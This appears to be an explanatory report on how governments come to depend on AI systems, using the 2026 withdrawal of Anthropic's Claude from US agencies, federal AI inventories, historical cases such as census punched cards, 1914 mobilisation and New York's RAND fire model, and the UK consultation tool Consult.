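# Government dependence on AI: how it arises, and what it does to accountability, legitimacy and state power

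## What it means for a government to depend on AI

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise documents, rank cases, decide claims and plan military operations. A government depends on an AI system when it could no longer do such a job adequately and on time without it. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The Treasury had roughly 100 engineers writing code with Claude, and FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* quotes a spokesman as saying they had moved to rival tools "easily". The Pentagon got six months to stop because, PBS reported, it already had the technology inside military platforms, but it needed longer.

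Both departments had the same product and the same order, but one needed the product more than the other. *Reliance* means using an AI system's output as an input to a decision, whether or not officials could decide without it. Treasury's engineers relied on Claude, and so did the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. The agency used Claude for drafting and "decision support", stopped within days and expected no effect on its work. *Dependence* is narrower and means that a government could not perform a function adequately and in time if it lost the system.

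The Pentagon looks much closer to dependence. In March its chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In September Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said about 90% of classified work had already moved, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The switch was complete by early October, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". He was a party to the quarrel with Anthropic and had reason to stress the danger, but the slow exit also suggests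 dependence. That evidence is not conclusive, because the Pentagon kept Claude running while it installed the alternatives. Nobody saw what a sudden loss would have done, and the department might have moved faster in an emergency.

*Entanglement* is dependence that links many government functions to a system and its supplier, often in both directions, so that neither side can leave without wide disruption. The Anthropic affair showed some of this on the government's side. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, used Claude in its cybersecurity centre through another firm's product, which ran on Amazon's cloud, so an official looking for contracts with Anthropic would not have found it. There was less sign that Anthropic depended on the government, since it refused the Pentagon's terms and accepted the loss of the work, which a fully entangled supplier could not easily have done.

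### A test for dependence

A government function depends on an AI system when its *replacement time*, R, is greater than its *tolerable outage*, T. Replacement time is how long it takes to restore the function without the system, and tolerable outage is how long the state can go without the function.

Suppose a ministry uses an AI tool to summarise all its meetings. If the tool fails one morning, somebody at that day's meeting can take notes instead. R is close to zero, and the ministry could probably wait several days for its minutes, so it does not depend on the tool even though it relies on it at every meeting.

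Suppose a welfare agency pays benefits through an AI system that would take nine months to replace, and claimants can manage for two weeks before they miss rent or go short of food. R is about 39 weeks and T is 2, so the agency is dependent. If the system failed, claimants would need other help for about 37 weeks. The agency can close this gap without giving up the AI system. It can shorten R by keeping an older system ready to run, or enough staff who know how to calculate payments by hand, or it can lengthen T by paying everyone last month's amount during repairs.

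The word "adequately" matters too, because a quick replacement may be a worse one. The State Department moved its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude to an OpenAI model within days. Defense One (2026) reported that the new model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than the old model's. That gap hardly matters for translating a letter, but it might matter a good deal for a briefing on a country whose government has changed since then. Someone has to decide whether the new model does the job adequately.

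How long an outage users can tolerate also depends on circumstances, so the result of the test can change from one day to another for the same tool. An analyst who can wait a week in a quiet month may not be able to wait an hour during an operation. Michael said in Fortune (2026) that he became alarmed after the January 2026 raid in Venezuela, when he wondered what would happen if the software went down or refused a request during "the next fight like this one".

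Replacement time can grow without anyone deciding that it should. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems. Losing such a tool, or never having it, makes an office slower, but the office isn't dependent on it as long as staff still have four hours for the task. If the office then takes on twelve times the work, or cuts its staff to match the faster pace, it can no longer finish the work in time without the tool.

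The test is the same whoever withdraws the system. In the Anthropic case, the government's own president ordered the withdrawal, and a court [paused that order](#) for civilian agencies a month later.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the US government, restored access to Anthropic's models (GSA, 2026). A supplier can also cut off access under someone else's orders. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two strongest models for all customers after a US export control order (DiMolfetta, 2026).

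### Four kinds of system

*Fixed-rule software* follows instructions that a person wrote, such as to reduce a payment by a set amount if the claimant's income is above a certain level. A *statistical risk score* estimates how likely an outcome is, such as a new offence or an overpayment. An algorithm finds patterns in past records that went with that outcome and uses them to score each new case. The US Department of Justice has a tool of this general type, called PATTERN, which predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend.

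A *language model* learns from very large amounts of text and produces new text in reply to a request. Thousands of State Department staff use StateChat, which runs on a language model, to summarise, draft and translate. An *agent* is usually a language model with permission to act. It can search a database, fill in a form, send it and go on to the next step with little human guidance. Someone normally reads a summary before anything happens, but an agent's action may take effect at once unless the agency has built in *human review*, a step in which a person can check, change or reject the output first.

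The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. Risk scores, language models and agents clearly fit this definition. Whether fixed-rule software counts as AI is disputed. The OECD describes it as the dominant form of AI research for decades, but notes that some people would not call it AI.

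Much of the evidence on what automation does to government still comes from fixed-rule software, whether or not one calls it AI. Agencies have used it for decades in financial decisions affecting large numbers of people, and courts and inquiries have had time to examine the results, as they did with Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for raising welfare debts. Language models have been in wide official use for only a few years. Some of the older evidence should apply well to them, because a caseworker who cannot override a computer's result is in much the same position whatever kind of system produced it. Evidence about errors applies less well, because an administrator can trace a fixed rule step by step but often cannot do so with a learned model.

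A less advanced system can be harder to replace than a more advanced one. Treasury's engineers had little trouble replacing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models available at the time) with others. Replacing an old payment program could take far longer, because years of legislation are written into its code.

### What dependence may change

*Discretion* is an official's legal power to decide how a rule applies to a particular case, for instance whether to waive a debt because the claimant is ill. *Accountability* means that a decision-maker must explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. For example, a minister is accountable to a parliamentary committee, and a benefits agency is accountable to a tribunal.

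*Legitimacy* has two senses that people often confuse. In the normative sense, it is a government's right to make binding decisions, and in the descriptive sense, it is people's belief that the government has that right. A government can have either without the other. *State capacity* is a government's practical ability to know its territory and population, raise revenue and carry out its decisions. A government can gain capacity without gaining legitimacy. For example, a system that pays claims in a day instead of a month adds to state capacity, even if it leaves the caseworker with no discretion and nobody who can explain the result to a tribunal.

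### How much governments use AI

The United States publishes an unusually detailed count of its government's AI uses. Most civilian agencies must list theirs every year for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees them. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington research institute Brookings, found more than 3,600 uses in 41 agencies for 2025. That was 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023.

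Most of these were not yet in full operation. The table combines the definitions in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) with the totals in *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's file.

| Stage | Meaning | Uses in 2025 | Share of uses with a known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | In development or purchase | 1,479 | 45% |
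| Pilot | In limited or trial use | 440 | 13% |
| Deployed | In active use for the agency's work | 1,040 | 32% |
| Retired | Discontinued since the last inventory | 314 | 10% |
| Not stated | | 338 | |

Nearly 60% of the listed uses with a known stage are in pre-deployment or pilot. An agency can hardly depend on a system it is still buying, so the headline total overstates how many listed systems could create dependence today.

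The growth rate also depends on which 2024 count is used and what agencies report. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105% from a 2024 count of 1,757. The 69% figure fits the 2024 count of about 2,133 in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much and that it had begun to report research projects it used to leave out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA in either year, the 69% increase falls to about 50%.

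Figures for other countries are coarser. In the OECD's 2023 Digital Government Index, 70% of the countries covered had used AI to improve their internal processes, and 33% had used it in designing or carrying out policy. The index leaves out the United States and Germany, among others, and it counts countries, while the American inventory counts uses, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The index does suggest that governments used AI for internal processes sooner than for policy.

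None of these numbers measures how much a decision depends on an AI system. The American inventory excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, so it never included the Pentagon's use of Claude. It also omitted Treasury's use of Claude, although Treasury is required to report. Agencies may list common drafting and summarising tools collectively, even though an OMB official said in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. A longer inventory doesn't necessarily mean greater dependence, either. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions to tens of millions of people, reported only 17 uses in service delivery and benefits processing, while NASA reported 425 uses of all kinds.

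OMB classes a use of AI as "high-impact" when its output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action with serious effects, and agencies put 445 uses, about 12% of the total, in that class. But they interpret "principal basis" differently. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement took uses out of the class when the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept the label on uses whose output was not the sole basis. Two offices in the Department of Justice listed what seems to be the same tool, PATTERN, but only one listed it as high-impact. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, told FedScoop that whether a system is the principal basis "can be really hard to tell", and that it would be much easier to ask whether it plays any part in the decision.

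Even a consistent label would not reveal dependence, because OMB's form has no field for how long the agency could manage without the system or how long a replacement would take. The form covers the vendor, the starting date and the data behind the model, plus a fail-safe and an appeal process for high-impact uses. When the order against Anthropic came, the AI office at the Department of Health and Human Services had to tell its divisions to start "understanding dependencies".

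## How earlier technologies changed the power of states

Long before AI, tax offices needed land maps, and armies needed railway timetables to assemble their troops. Such tools let states do things they could not do before. They also shifted power within the state, usually to the people who ran them or could read their results, and states became unable to manage without some of them. Historians still disagree about how much the tools themselves changed and how much rulers would have done anyway.

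### Land maps, surnames and censuses

For most of history, central governments did not know who owned which field or what grew there. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott called the premodern state "partially blind". One village might measure land by the days it took to plough, and the next by the seed it took to sow. A man might go by his father's name at home and by his trade in the market. Local people understood these customs, but a tax collector from outside had to ask the landlord or the village headman, who often had reasons to mislead him.

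Scott calls the remedy *legibility*. A society is legible when officials can understand it from a distance, through standard categories and records. States made land legible by drawing cadastral maps, which show the size of every plot and who owes tax on it, and made people legible by requiring permanent surnames. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines sent a catalogue of surnames to the provinces. Local officials gave the names out page by page, so in some towns nearly everyone's surname began with the same letter. With these records and a census, a government could work out how many men it could conscript and how much tax to expect.

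Power passed from the landlord and the headman to the central officials who held the records. Those officials could also make society fit the records. Scott notes that they can often "make the categories stick", because the state can insist on treating people according to them. If a map can record only one owner per field, villagers who always grazed their animals there after the harvest may lose that right because nobody wrote it down. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, which indicated a house's size and could be counted from the street. People responded by building houses with fewer of them, which made the count a worse guide to size.

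Records of land and people can take decades to create or replace. Napoleon's government began to survey France plot by plot in 1807, and its successors finished around 1850. In May 1871, in the last days of the Paris Commune, fires destroyed both copies of the city's older registers of births, marriages and deaths, which held about eight million entries. Officials asked families to bring in any certificates they had at home, and after about 25 years they had rebuilt roughly a third of the entries.

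Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* points out that Scott's book won admirers from the left to the free-market right. Some critics find it too sweeping. In Cato Unbound's *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), the economist Brad DeLong objected that a state which cannot see society "cannot help curb roving bandits or local notables". Peasants in such a state may escape the tax collector but be at the mercy of landlords whom its judges can't find. DeLong accepted Scott's other point, that a state with a clear view of society cannot protect people from its own fits of terror.

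Another objection is that Scott gives the state nearly all the initiative, when ordinary people often wanted records too. English parishes recorded baptisms, marriages and burials from 1538, and families used the entries to prove inheritances. But Scott's claim is narrower than many summaries of it. He argued that legibility leads to disaster when combined with great faith in planning, an authoritarian state willing to impose its plans, and a society too weak to resist.

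### The telegraph

Maps and registers helped governments learn about their provinces, but orders still travelled only as fast as a horse or a ship. In June 1812 Britain withdrew the trade restrictions that were a main American grievance, but Congress declared war the same month, before the news could cross the Atlantic. Ambassadors and colonial governors could wait months for a reply, so they had to make many decisions themselves.

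The telegraph cut the wait to hours where a line existed, as between London and Bombay from 1870. Foreign ministers and cabinets could now follow a negotiation and change their instructions while it went on. According to Spokojny (2023), in *Review Essay 516*, the British statesman Lord Palmerston exclaimed, "By God, this is the end of diplomacy!" when he received his first diplomatic telegram. He expected ambassadors to become obsolete.

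Governments then came to depend on cables that other governments could cut or read. When a French expedition met a British force at Fashoda on the upper Nile in 1898, the French commander's quickest way to reach Paris was a telegraph line that Britain controlled. Britain cut Germany's Atlantic cables at the start of the First World War, so in January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a secret offer of alliance with Mexico over a line that the American government had let German diplomats use. The line ran through Britain, where codebreakers read the message, and its publication helped to bring the United States into the war. The telegram is one of the main cases in *Under the Wire* (Nickles, 2003), a history of how the telegraph changed diplomacy.

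The shift of power to the capital was far from complete, as two British wars show. In 1878 London could telegraph India directly. The cabinet told the viceroy, Lord Lytton, to hold back a mission to Afghanistan, but he sent it anyway, by a route the cabinet had not wanted. The Afghans turned it back, and Britain was at war with them within two months. South Africa had no cable to London until the end of 1879, and the high commissioner there, Sir Bartle Frere, gave the Zulu king an ultimatum that the cabinet didn't want and started a war. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that a telegraph line to the capital is not enough to make distant officials obey it.

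One reason is that governments base their decisions on what their officials abroad choose to report. Telegrams were expensive, so they were short and left out a great deal. David Lindsey's book *Delegated Diplomacy*, which Spokojny reviewed, argues that diplomats remain valuable in an age of instant communication because those who win their hosts' trust get better information. Christopher Meyer, a former British ambassador to Washington, holds that the telegraph did not change the basic work of diplomacy, which is to win friends in foreign governments and negotiate with them. Ambassadors have an interest in saying so, but states did keep their embassies, which they would have had little reason to do if the telegraph could replace them.

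It is also unclear whether faster messages led to better decisions. In late 1861 an American warship took two Confederate envoys off a British mail steamer, the *Trent*, and Britain and the United States came close to war. The first Atlantic cable had failed three years earlier, so each exchange took weeks, which gave both sides time to calm down. With a working cable, the two governments might have rushed into war, though they might also have settled the dispute sooner.

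### Punched cards and population registers

By the late nineteenth century, governments were collecting more facts than clerks could easily count by hand. Counting the results of the 1880 US census took most of the decade. For the 1890 census, Herman Hollerith, an engineer who had worked on the 1880 census, supplied an electrical counting machine. A clerk punched a card for each person, and the position of each hole stood for a fact such as age or birthplace. Another clerk placed the card in a press, where pins passed through the holes and completed electrical circuits that moved counters. The Census Office had a population total by the end of 1890.

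Hollerith leased his machines rather than selling them, which gave him leverage over the Census Bureau. After the 1900 census the two disputed his charges, and the bureau's own workshop built machines for the 1910 census. Replacing him took about five years, which the bureau could tolerate because it ran the census only every ten years. The bureau had therefore escaped dependence on Hollerith, judged by whether a supplier can be replaced within the longest outage the customer can tolerate.

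Social Security, the American public pension scheme, had less room for delay, because workers could not have waited ten years for their records. It began collecting contributions in 1937 and had to credit the wages of more than 30 million workers to separate accounts every year. IBM, which had grown out of Hollerith's firm, built a new machine called the collator, which could merge two sets of cards in order. Without such machines, the agency would have needed a huge staff of clerks.

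The same kind of knowledge could help a government find people to kill them. Dutch municipalities had long kept up-to-date registers of their residents, which recorded religion. After the German invasion of 1940, J. L. Lentz, the civil servant in charge of population registration, developed an elaborate identity card to go with them. According to Consider the Source New York's *Netherlands During Holocaust*, the occupiers ordered Jews to register in January 1941, which identified about 160,000 people, including some with only one or two Jewish grandparents. The occupiers classed about 140,000 as fully Jewish.

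Three quarters of those 140,000 people did not survive. In France, about a quarter of some 320,000 Jews died (Griffioen and Zeller, 2006, *Anti-Jewish Policy and Organization of the Deportations in France and the Netherlands*). In Belgium, about 40% died. Dutch historians have long considered the careful registration an important reason why the Dutch death rate was so high.

France had registers as well, though. René Carmille, who ran the Vichy government's punched-card statistical service, worked for the resistance and died in the Dachau concentration camp. Historians disagree about how much he delayed the sorting of data on Jews. The Paris police did not need his machines, because they had made a paper card index when Jews had to register in 1940. For the great round-up of July 1942, they took out about 27,000 cards and arrested about 13,000 people. They had addresses for the others, but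 many had received warnings and were not at home.

Historians point to other differences between the two countries. A Nazi civilian commissioner ran the Netherlands and the SS was strong there, while a German military administration ran occupied France alongside Vichy. Vichy readily handed over foreign Jews but grew more reluctant to hand over French citizens after church leaders protested in the summer of 1942. Germany did not occupy southern France until that November, and some people could escape from there to Spain or Switzerland. More than half of Dutch Jews lived in Amsterdam, and the Netherlands was small and flat, with German-held territory across every land border.

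Reliance on local officials does not explain the gap on its own. EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, a teaching text from a European network for Holocaust research, notes that the occupiers left day-to-day administration to local civil servants in France and Belgium as well as the Netherlands.

The strongest evidence that the register was not the whole explanation is the variation in survival within the Netherlands. Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, found that survival varied systematically with individual, local and regional characteristics, and warned that national percentages hide this. The order to register and the identity card applied nationwide, so they can't account for most of the differences between Dutch towns, though they may still have raised the death rate everywhere.

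Such records were also hard to destroy. On 11 April 1944, at the request of the Dutch resistance, Allied aircraft bombed the Kleykamp building in The Hague, which held copies of the identity card records. According to *Afrekening met de 'Nederlandse paradox' in de Holocaust* in Wynia's Week, the raid killed 62 people, burned only part of the archive, and came too late for the Jews whom the Germans had already deported. Scott wrote that officials could in principle have used the Dutch records as easily "to feed the Jews as to deport them". Governments did use population registers to ration food, and a register complete enough for rationing can also be used to find people for other purposes.

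### Railway mobilisation in 1914

Railways let European states call up millions of reservists and carry them to a frontier in about two weeks. Armies of that size relied on the consent of ordinary men, who gained rights partly in return. According to HistoryNet, mobilisation also depended on intricate railway plans, and each power feared that an enemy would mobilise first. Within governments, power moved to the general staffs and their railway sections, because hardly anyone else understood the plans.

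For years, the German general staff kept a second plan ready for sending most of the army east against Russia. In 1913 the staff stopped updating that plan and worked only on the one that began with an attack on France through Belgium.

On the afternoon of 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II signed the order to mobilise. Minutes later a telegram arrived in which the German ambassador in London suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack it. Wilhelm was delighted and told the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to march the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men, and that the result would be an armed mob without supplies. Late that night Wilhelm learned that the ambassador had misunderstood the British, and he let the planned attack in the west go ahead.

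In *War by Timetable* (1969), the historian A. J. P. Taylor used episodes like this one to argue that mobilisation plans led to the First World War. Taylor wrote that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". Each power's plan depended on speed, so once one mobilised, the rest felt they had to follow, and the German plan went straight from mobilisation to invasion.

Hermann von Staab, a German general and railway specialist, denied that the railways had left the Kaiser no choice. When Moltke's account came out in the 1920s, Staab took it as a slur on the army's railway staff and published a book of charts in reply. He claimed that if the order had come on 1 August, the railways could have had four of the seven German armies in the east by 15 August, about when the actual western deployment finished, with three left to defend the west. His wish to defend the railway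 staff is a reason for caution, as is the fact that he worked this out on paper years later. But Moltke did send two corps by rail from the west to East Prussia at the end of August 1914, so the railways could move troops across the country in the middle of a campaign.

If Staab was right, Moltke's "cannot" meant something closer to "should not". Moltke believed in the western plan and thought changing it would be a disaster. The Kaiser could not check his claim on the spot and had no alternative plan to order.

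Marc Trachtenberg attacked the wider thesis in a 1990 essay, arguing that the political leaders of 1914 did not lose control to their generals. In his account, they made their decisions knowing what mobilisation meant, above all that for Germany it meant war. Holger Herwig goes further in *The Marne, 1914*, writing that no government, in deciding for war, "referred even in passing to an inexorable timetable". *War Planning*, which Herwig edited with Richard Hamilton, describes the plans as less fixed than Taylor suggests, with anxious planners making "last-minute reversals". A 2017 H-Diplo forum still called the issue a "vexed question".

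The two sides are partly discussing different decisions. Trachtenberg and Herwig ask why governments chose war, and their argument on that question seems stronger. Moltke's refusal came after Germany had mobilised, when the remaining decision was which country to attack. The lack of an eastern plan mattered at that point because it left the Kaiser with only one usable option when he wanted another.

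### The New York fire model

The last case comes closest to present-day AI, because the tool produced recommendations. Between 1963 and 1968, fire alarms in New York City rose from 116,000 a year to 227,000, while the number of firefighters hardly changed. Some companies (crews with their own engine or ladder truck) went out more than 8,000 times a year. In 1968 the city brought in the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had grown out of work for the US Air Force, and the two set up the New York City-RAND Institute. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) gives an insider's account, since Kolesar worked on the project.

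The researchers spent months cleaning up punched cards that recorded five years of alarms, then built a computer simulation of the fire service. Some of their early findings were useful. The department had tried to relieve its busiest company, Engine 82 in the Bronx, by putting a second company, Engine 85, in the same firehouse, but both were soon among the busiest in the city. The simulation showed that this happened because dispatchers had orders to send three engines to every alarm if three were free, so the new engine mostly went along as an extra to rubbish fires and false alarms. The city began sending fewer companies to alarms that were probably minor. The project cost the city about $500,000 a year and, by its own count, saved $5 million a year.

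The model for deciding how many companies an area needed was much simpler. It rested on a "square root law", which Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, an extract from their 1998 book, describe in this form:

response time = k × √(A ÷ (C − U))

A is the size of the area, C is the number of companies stationed there, U is the number busy elsewhere at a given moment, and k is a constant that depends on how fast fire engines travel. The researchers estimated U from the other main inputs, the alarm rate and the time each alarm took.

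Suppose two districts are the same size. One has sixteen available fire companies and an average response time of two minutes. The other has four, so its average is four minutes. Closing one company adds about 4 seconds to the average in the first district and about 37 seconds in the second, so a planner who wants to do the least damage to response times will close one in the first. But the city had probably put sixteen companies there because the district had so many fires. The effect also depends on the estimate of how many companies are busy. If six of the sixteen are out at other fires, closing one adds about 8 seconds instead of 4.

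The fire commissioner, John O'Hagan, described the procedure in an affidavit. The department sorted the city into 21 regions with seven types of fire hazard. It used the model to find areas where the average response time was unusually low for their type, then picked companies within those areas after working out the effect on distance, time and workload. From 1975 a second model helped to choose the individual firehouse by estimating the travel time to every alarm box before and after each possible closure.

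Response time was a proxy for deaths and damage, which the city wanted to reduce. In a 1975 article quoted by Thomson (2012) in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*, the RAND team openly "presumed" that quicker responses would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". Some evidence supported the assumption. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* used data from 115,000 building fires and found that, in nine out of ten cases examined, more fires were serious on arrival when the engine had further to come.

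But an area with a low average response time could still be dangerous. Thomson mapped more than 21,000 serious fires from 2002 to 2010 and found that the areas with quick responses also had heavy losses, because in good times the city had put fire companies where the fires were. In bad times, those areas looked as if they had companies to spare.

The model also measured travel time only as far as the alarm box. According to Wallace and Wallace, getting water on the fire could take another two to ten minutes, and longer in a crowded tenement than in a family house. They also complain that the researchers timed only 15 units, 11 of them in Lower Manhattan. Green and Kolesar reply in effect that later work in other cities confirmed the travel-time formula. Both points can be true, because a formula can predict driving times well and still leave out most of what makes a fire deadly.

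In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others. It planned to close eight more in December 1974, including Engines 13, 203 and 272. Many of the companies it closed or moved in these years were "second sections", extra companies that shared a firehouse with a busy one, so the firehouse often stayed open. In 1974 these included the second sections of Engines 41 and 50 in the Bronx and Engine 91 in Manhattan. Green and Kolesar write that by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies. The Wallaces count 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975 alone. The counts differ partly over whether to include companies that moved a few streets away.

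Within the city, the model strengthened the mayor and the fire chiefs against the firefighters' union and the neighbourhoods. When residents sued over the closures of December 1974, in *Towns v. Beame* (1974), Judge Cannella had to decide only whether the closures were discriminatory, and he declined to judge whether they were wise. He assumed for the sake of argument that seven of the eight areas were mainly home to racial minorities, but still ruled for the city because it had chosen the companies "solely upon the neutral, non-racial, scientific and empirical data". RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974), however, describes the recent changes as "based partially" on the institute's analysis, and Green and Kolesar say that other considerations also played a part, "some overtly political".

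The city relied on the model but did not depend on it to choose which fire companies to close, because chiefs had opened and closed companies for a century without one. But they would have found it hard to replace the scientific case they took to court. The city came closer to depending on another of the institute's programs, which from 1975 suggested which companies should move to cover for those already out at fires. At the peak, it did this many times a day.

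#### Did the model cause the fires?

The Bronx lost more than 100,000 housing units between 1970 and 1981, about a fifth of its stock, according to Urban Omnibus' *Fighting Fire*. Wallace and Wallace blame the fire service cuts. They argue that slower and smaller responses let fires spread, landlords abandoned damaged blocks, and the empty buildings burned in turn, so that fire moved through poor neighbourhoods like a contagious disease. Joe Flood made a similar case to a wider public in his book *The Fires*, and Gizmodo summed it up in the title *How Bad Data Caused the Fires That Leveled the Bronx*.

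Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, in a rebuttal of *The Fires*, defends the fire chief, and writes of him as family. Some of her corrections are convincing all the same. Flood wrote that one Bronx census tract had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. She shows from the census that 836 was the number of housing units, and that it had risen to 1,009. She also gives the department's figures for fires in buildings:

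| Year | New York City | Bronx |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 47,492 | 10,937 |
| 1975 | 54,957 | 13,738 |
| 1976 | 56,810 | 13,996 |
| 1977 | 50,941 | 12,120 |
| 1978 | 44,670 | 10,054 |

Between 1969 and 1976 such fires rose by 28% in the Bronx and 20% in the city as a whole. That is consistent with the Wallaces' account, but also with any other cause that affected the Bronx more than the rest of the city. Deaths fit their account less well, because they peaked at 310 in 1970, before the first closures, and were 289 in 1976.

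Bench Ansfield's *Born in Flames* (2025) gives a different main cause. As The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?* explains, a federal scheme of the late 1960s made fire insurance available in Black and Latino neighbourhoods, often for far more than a building was worth, so a landlord could earn more by burning a building than by renting it out. A Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago study suggests that the scheme led to 13,000 extra fires in New York State in one year. Buildings also burned in many other American cities in the same decade.

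The wave of fires was well under way before any company closed, so it seems unlikely that the model started it. The model probably made some fires worse, since the cuts fell on places with many fires and RAND's own data linked distance to damage, but nobody has a good estimate of how many. Mayors decided that the city should save money on its fire service. Without a model, they might still have closed companies in the same neighbourhoods, where people had the least influence.

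### How far the comparison with AI goes

In all five cases, somebody gained power because others relied on them for the tool's results. Moltke could tell the Kaiser what the railways allowed, and O'Hagan could tell a judge what the data required. An AI system can put its operators or its supplier in the same position. The older cases also suggest that the alternatives a government gives up affect its dependence as much as the technology it adopts. The Census Bureau could leave Hollerith because it built its own machines, whereas the German staff had let its second plan lapse and had no alternative to offer when the Kaiser asked.

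Earlier methods and AI also share the weakness of relying on simple measures. Officials used windows as a measure of house size and minutes as a measure of lives saved, because they could count windows and minutes. A statistical risk score has the same problem when it is trained on arrests, which stand in for crimes because nobody has a record of all crimes.

Language models differ from these earlier tools in two important ways. First, none of the earlier tools gave advice in natural language. The fire model produced travel times, and a chief had to turn them into a recommendation and put his name to it. A language model can write the recommendation itself, with reasons, in the style of a competent official, so the reader may find it harder to tell calculation from judgement. Second, the Wallaces could attack the square root law because it fits on one line, but no outsider can check a language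 model's advice in that way, because the model has billions of learned parameters.

These tools also could not act by themselves. Clerks had to pull cards from the index and policemen had to knock on doors, and some of them warned the families first. Lytton ignored his telegrams, and New York firefighters who disliked the timing experiments threw the stopwatches against the firehouse wall. This need for people slowed governments down whether they were doing good or harm. An AI agent can stop a payment or send a letter without a clerk.

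## How AI output enters government decisions

Most government use of AI is less direct than having an agent stop a payment. Someone asks a model to sort letters or summarize a report, an official reads the result, and a decision follows days or weeks later. By then, few people may know that a model was used.

Suppose a health ministry is considering restricting disposable vapes. Officials gather evidence and public views, summarise them and list the options. They draft a rule, a minister approves it, and inspectors enforce it. An AI model can do part of the work at every stage, and whenever it does, officials may miss something they used to see.

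| Stage | What the model receives | What it returns | What officials may no longer see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Thousands of public responses, or a search request | Themes with counts, or search results | Unusual responses, and sources the search missed |
| Summarising | Long reports or transcripts | A page or two | Details left out, and the original wording |
| Listing options | The summary and a question | A few options with pros and cons | Options left out |
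| Drafting | The chosen option and older rules | A complete draft | Problems that come up during writing |
| Approval | A draft or a case file | A recommendation or a label | The evidence behind it |
| Execution | The approved rule and a list of cases | Letters, payments or cancellations | Individual cases, until someone complains |

Officials can usually still open the original documents. But these tools save time largely because people read less of them.

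### Gathering public views

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its own tool, Consult, finds common themes in the answers to a question, and officials edit the list. A language model then labels each answer with the themes that fit. The tool makes no policy decisions, according to DSIT's *Consult*, the technology department's record of it.

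Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested it on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. They work for the government team that built it. Expert reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 60% of responses, and its average F1 score was 0.76. F1 measures how closely two sets of labels match:

F1 = 2 × shared labels ÷ (2 × shared labels + labels only Consult chose + labels only the reviewer chose)

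If Consult picks themes A and B and the reviewer picks A, B and C, F1 is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. A perfect match scores 1, but two human reviewers in an earlier test scored 0.81 against each other. The Scottish result may slightly overstate how well Consult performs, because the reviewers saw its labels before choosing their own and spent a median of 23 seconds on each response.

A review of the water industry brought in more than 50,000 responses. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the AI tool Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts checked the results in 22 hours. Consult's agreement with two groups of reviewers scored 0.79 and 0.82, higher than the 0.74 between the groups themselves. The government hopes that the tool will eventually save 75,000 days of work a year. Slow analysis also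 holds up the policy that people were consulted about.

Consult did worse at identifying arguments missing from its own list of themes. The Scottish reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times and Consult used it 47 times. The reviewers sometimes used it by mistake or for plainly negative comments, but they also used it for arguments that the list did not cover. They later said that most of these arguments had been on a longer list before Consult condensed it. Officials had seen both lists and could have put the themes back.

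A ranking of themes helps a minister see what most respondents think, but is much less useful for finding the one engineer who has spotted that the proposed rule won't work. The water review's staff so also read stakeholders' submissions in detail to address this. The UK government has said it will use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response individually.

Fraudulent responses can also distort the counts. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes a newspaper report of a University of Edinburgh study of a 2023 British consultation on vapes. The health department identified 76% of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent, and almost all of the bots opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported the plans. Support would have appeared to be about 19% if every bot had opposed the plans and nobody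 had noticed.

### Summarising

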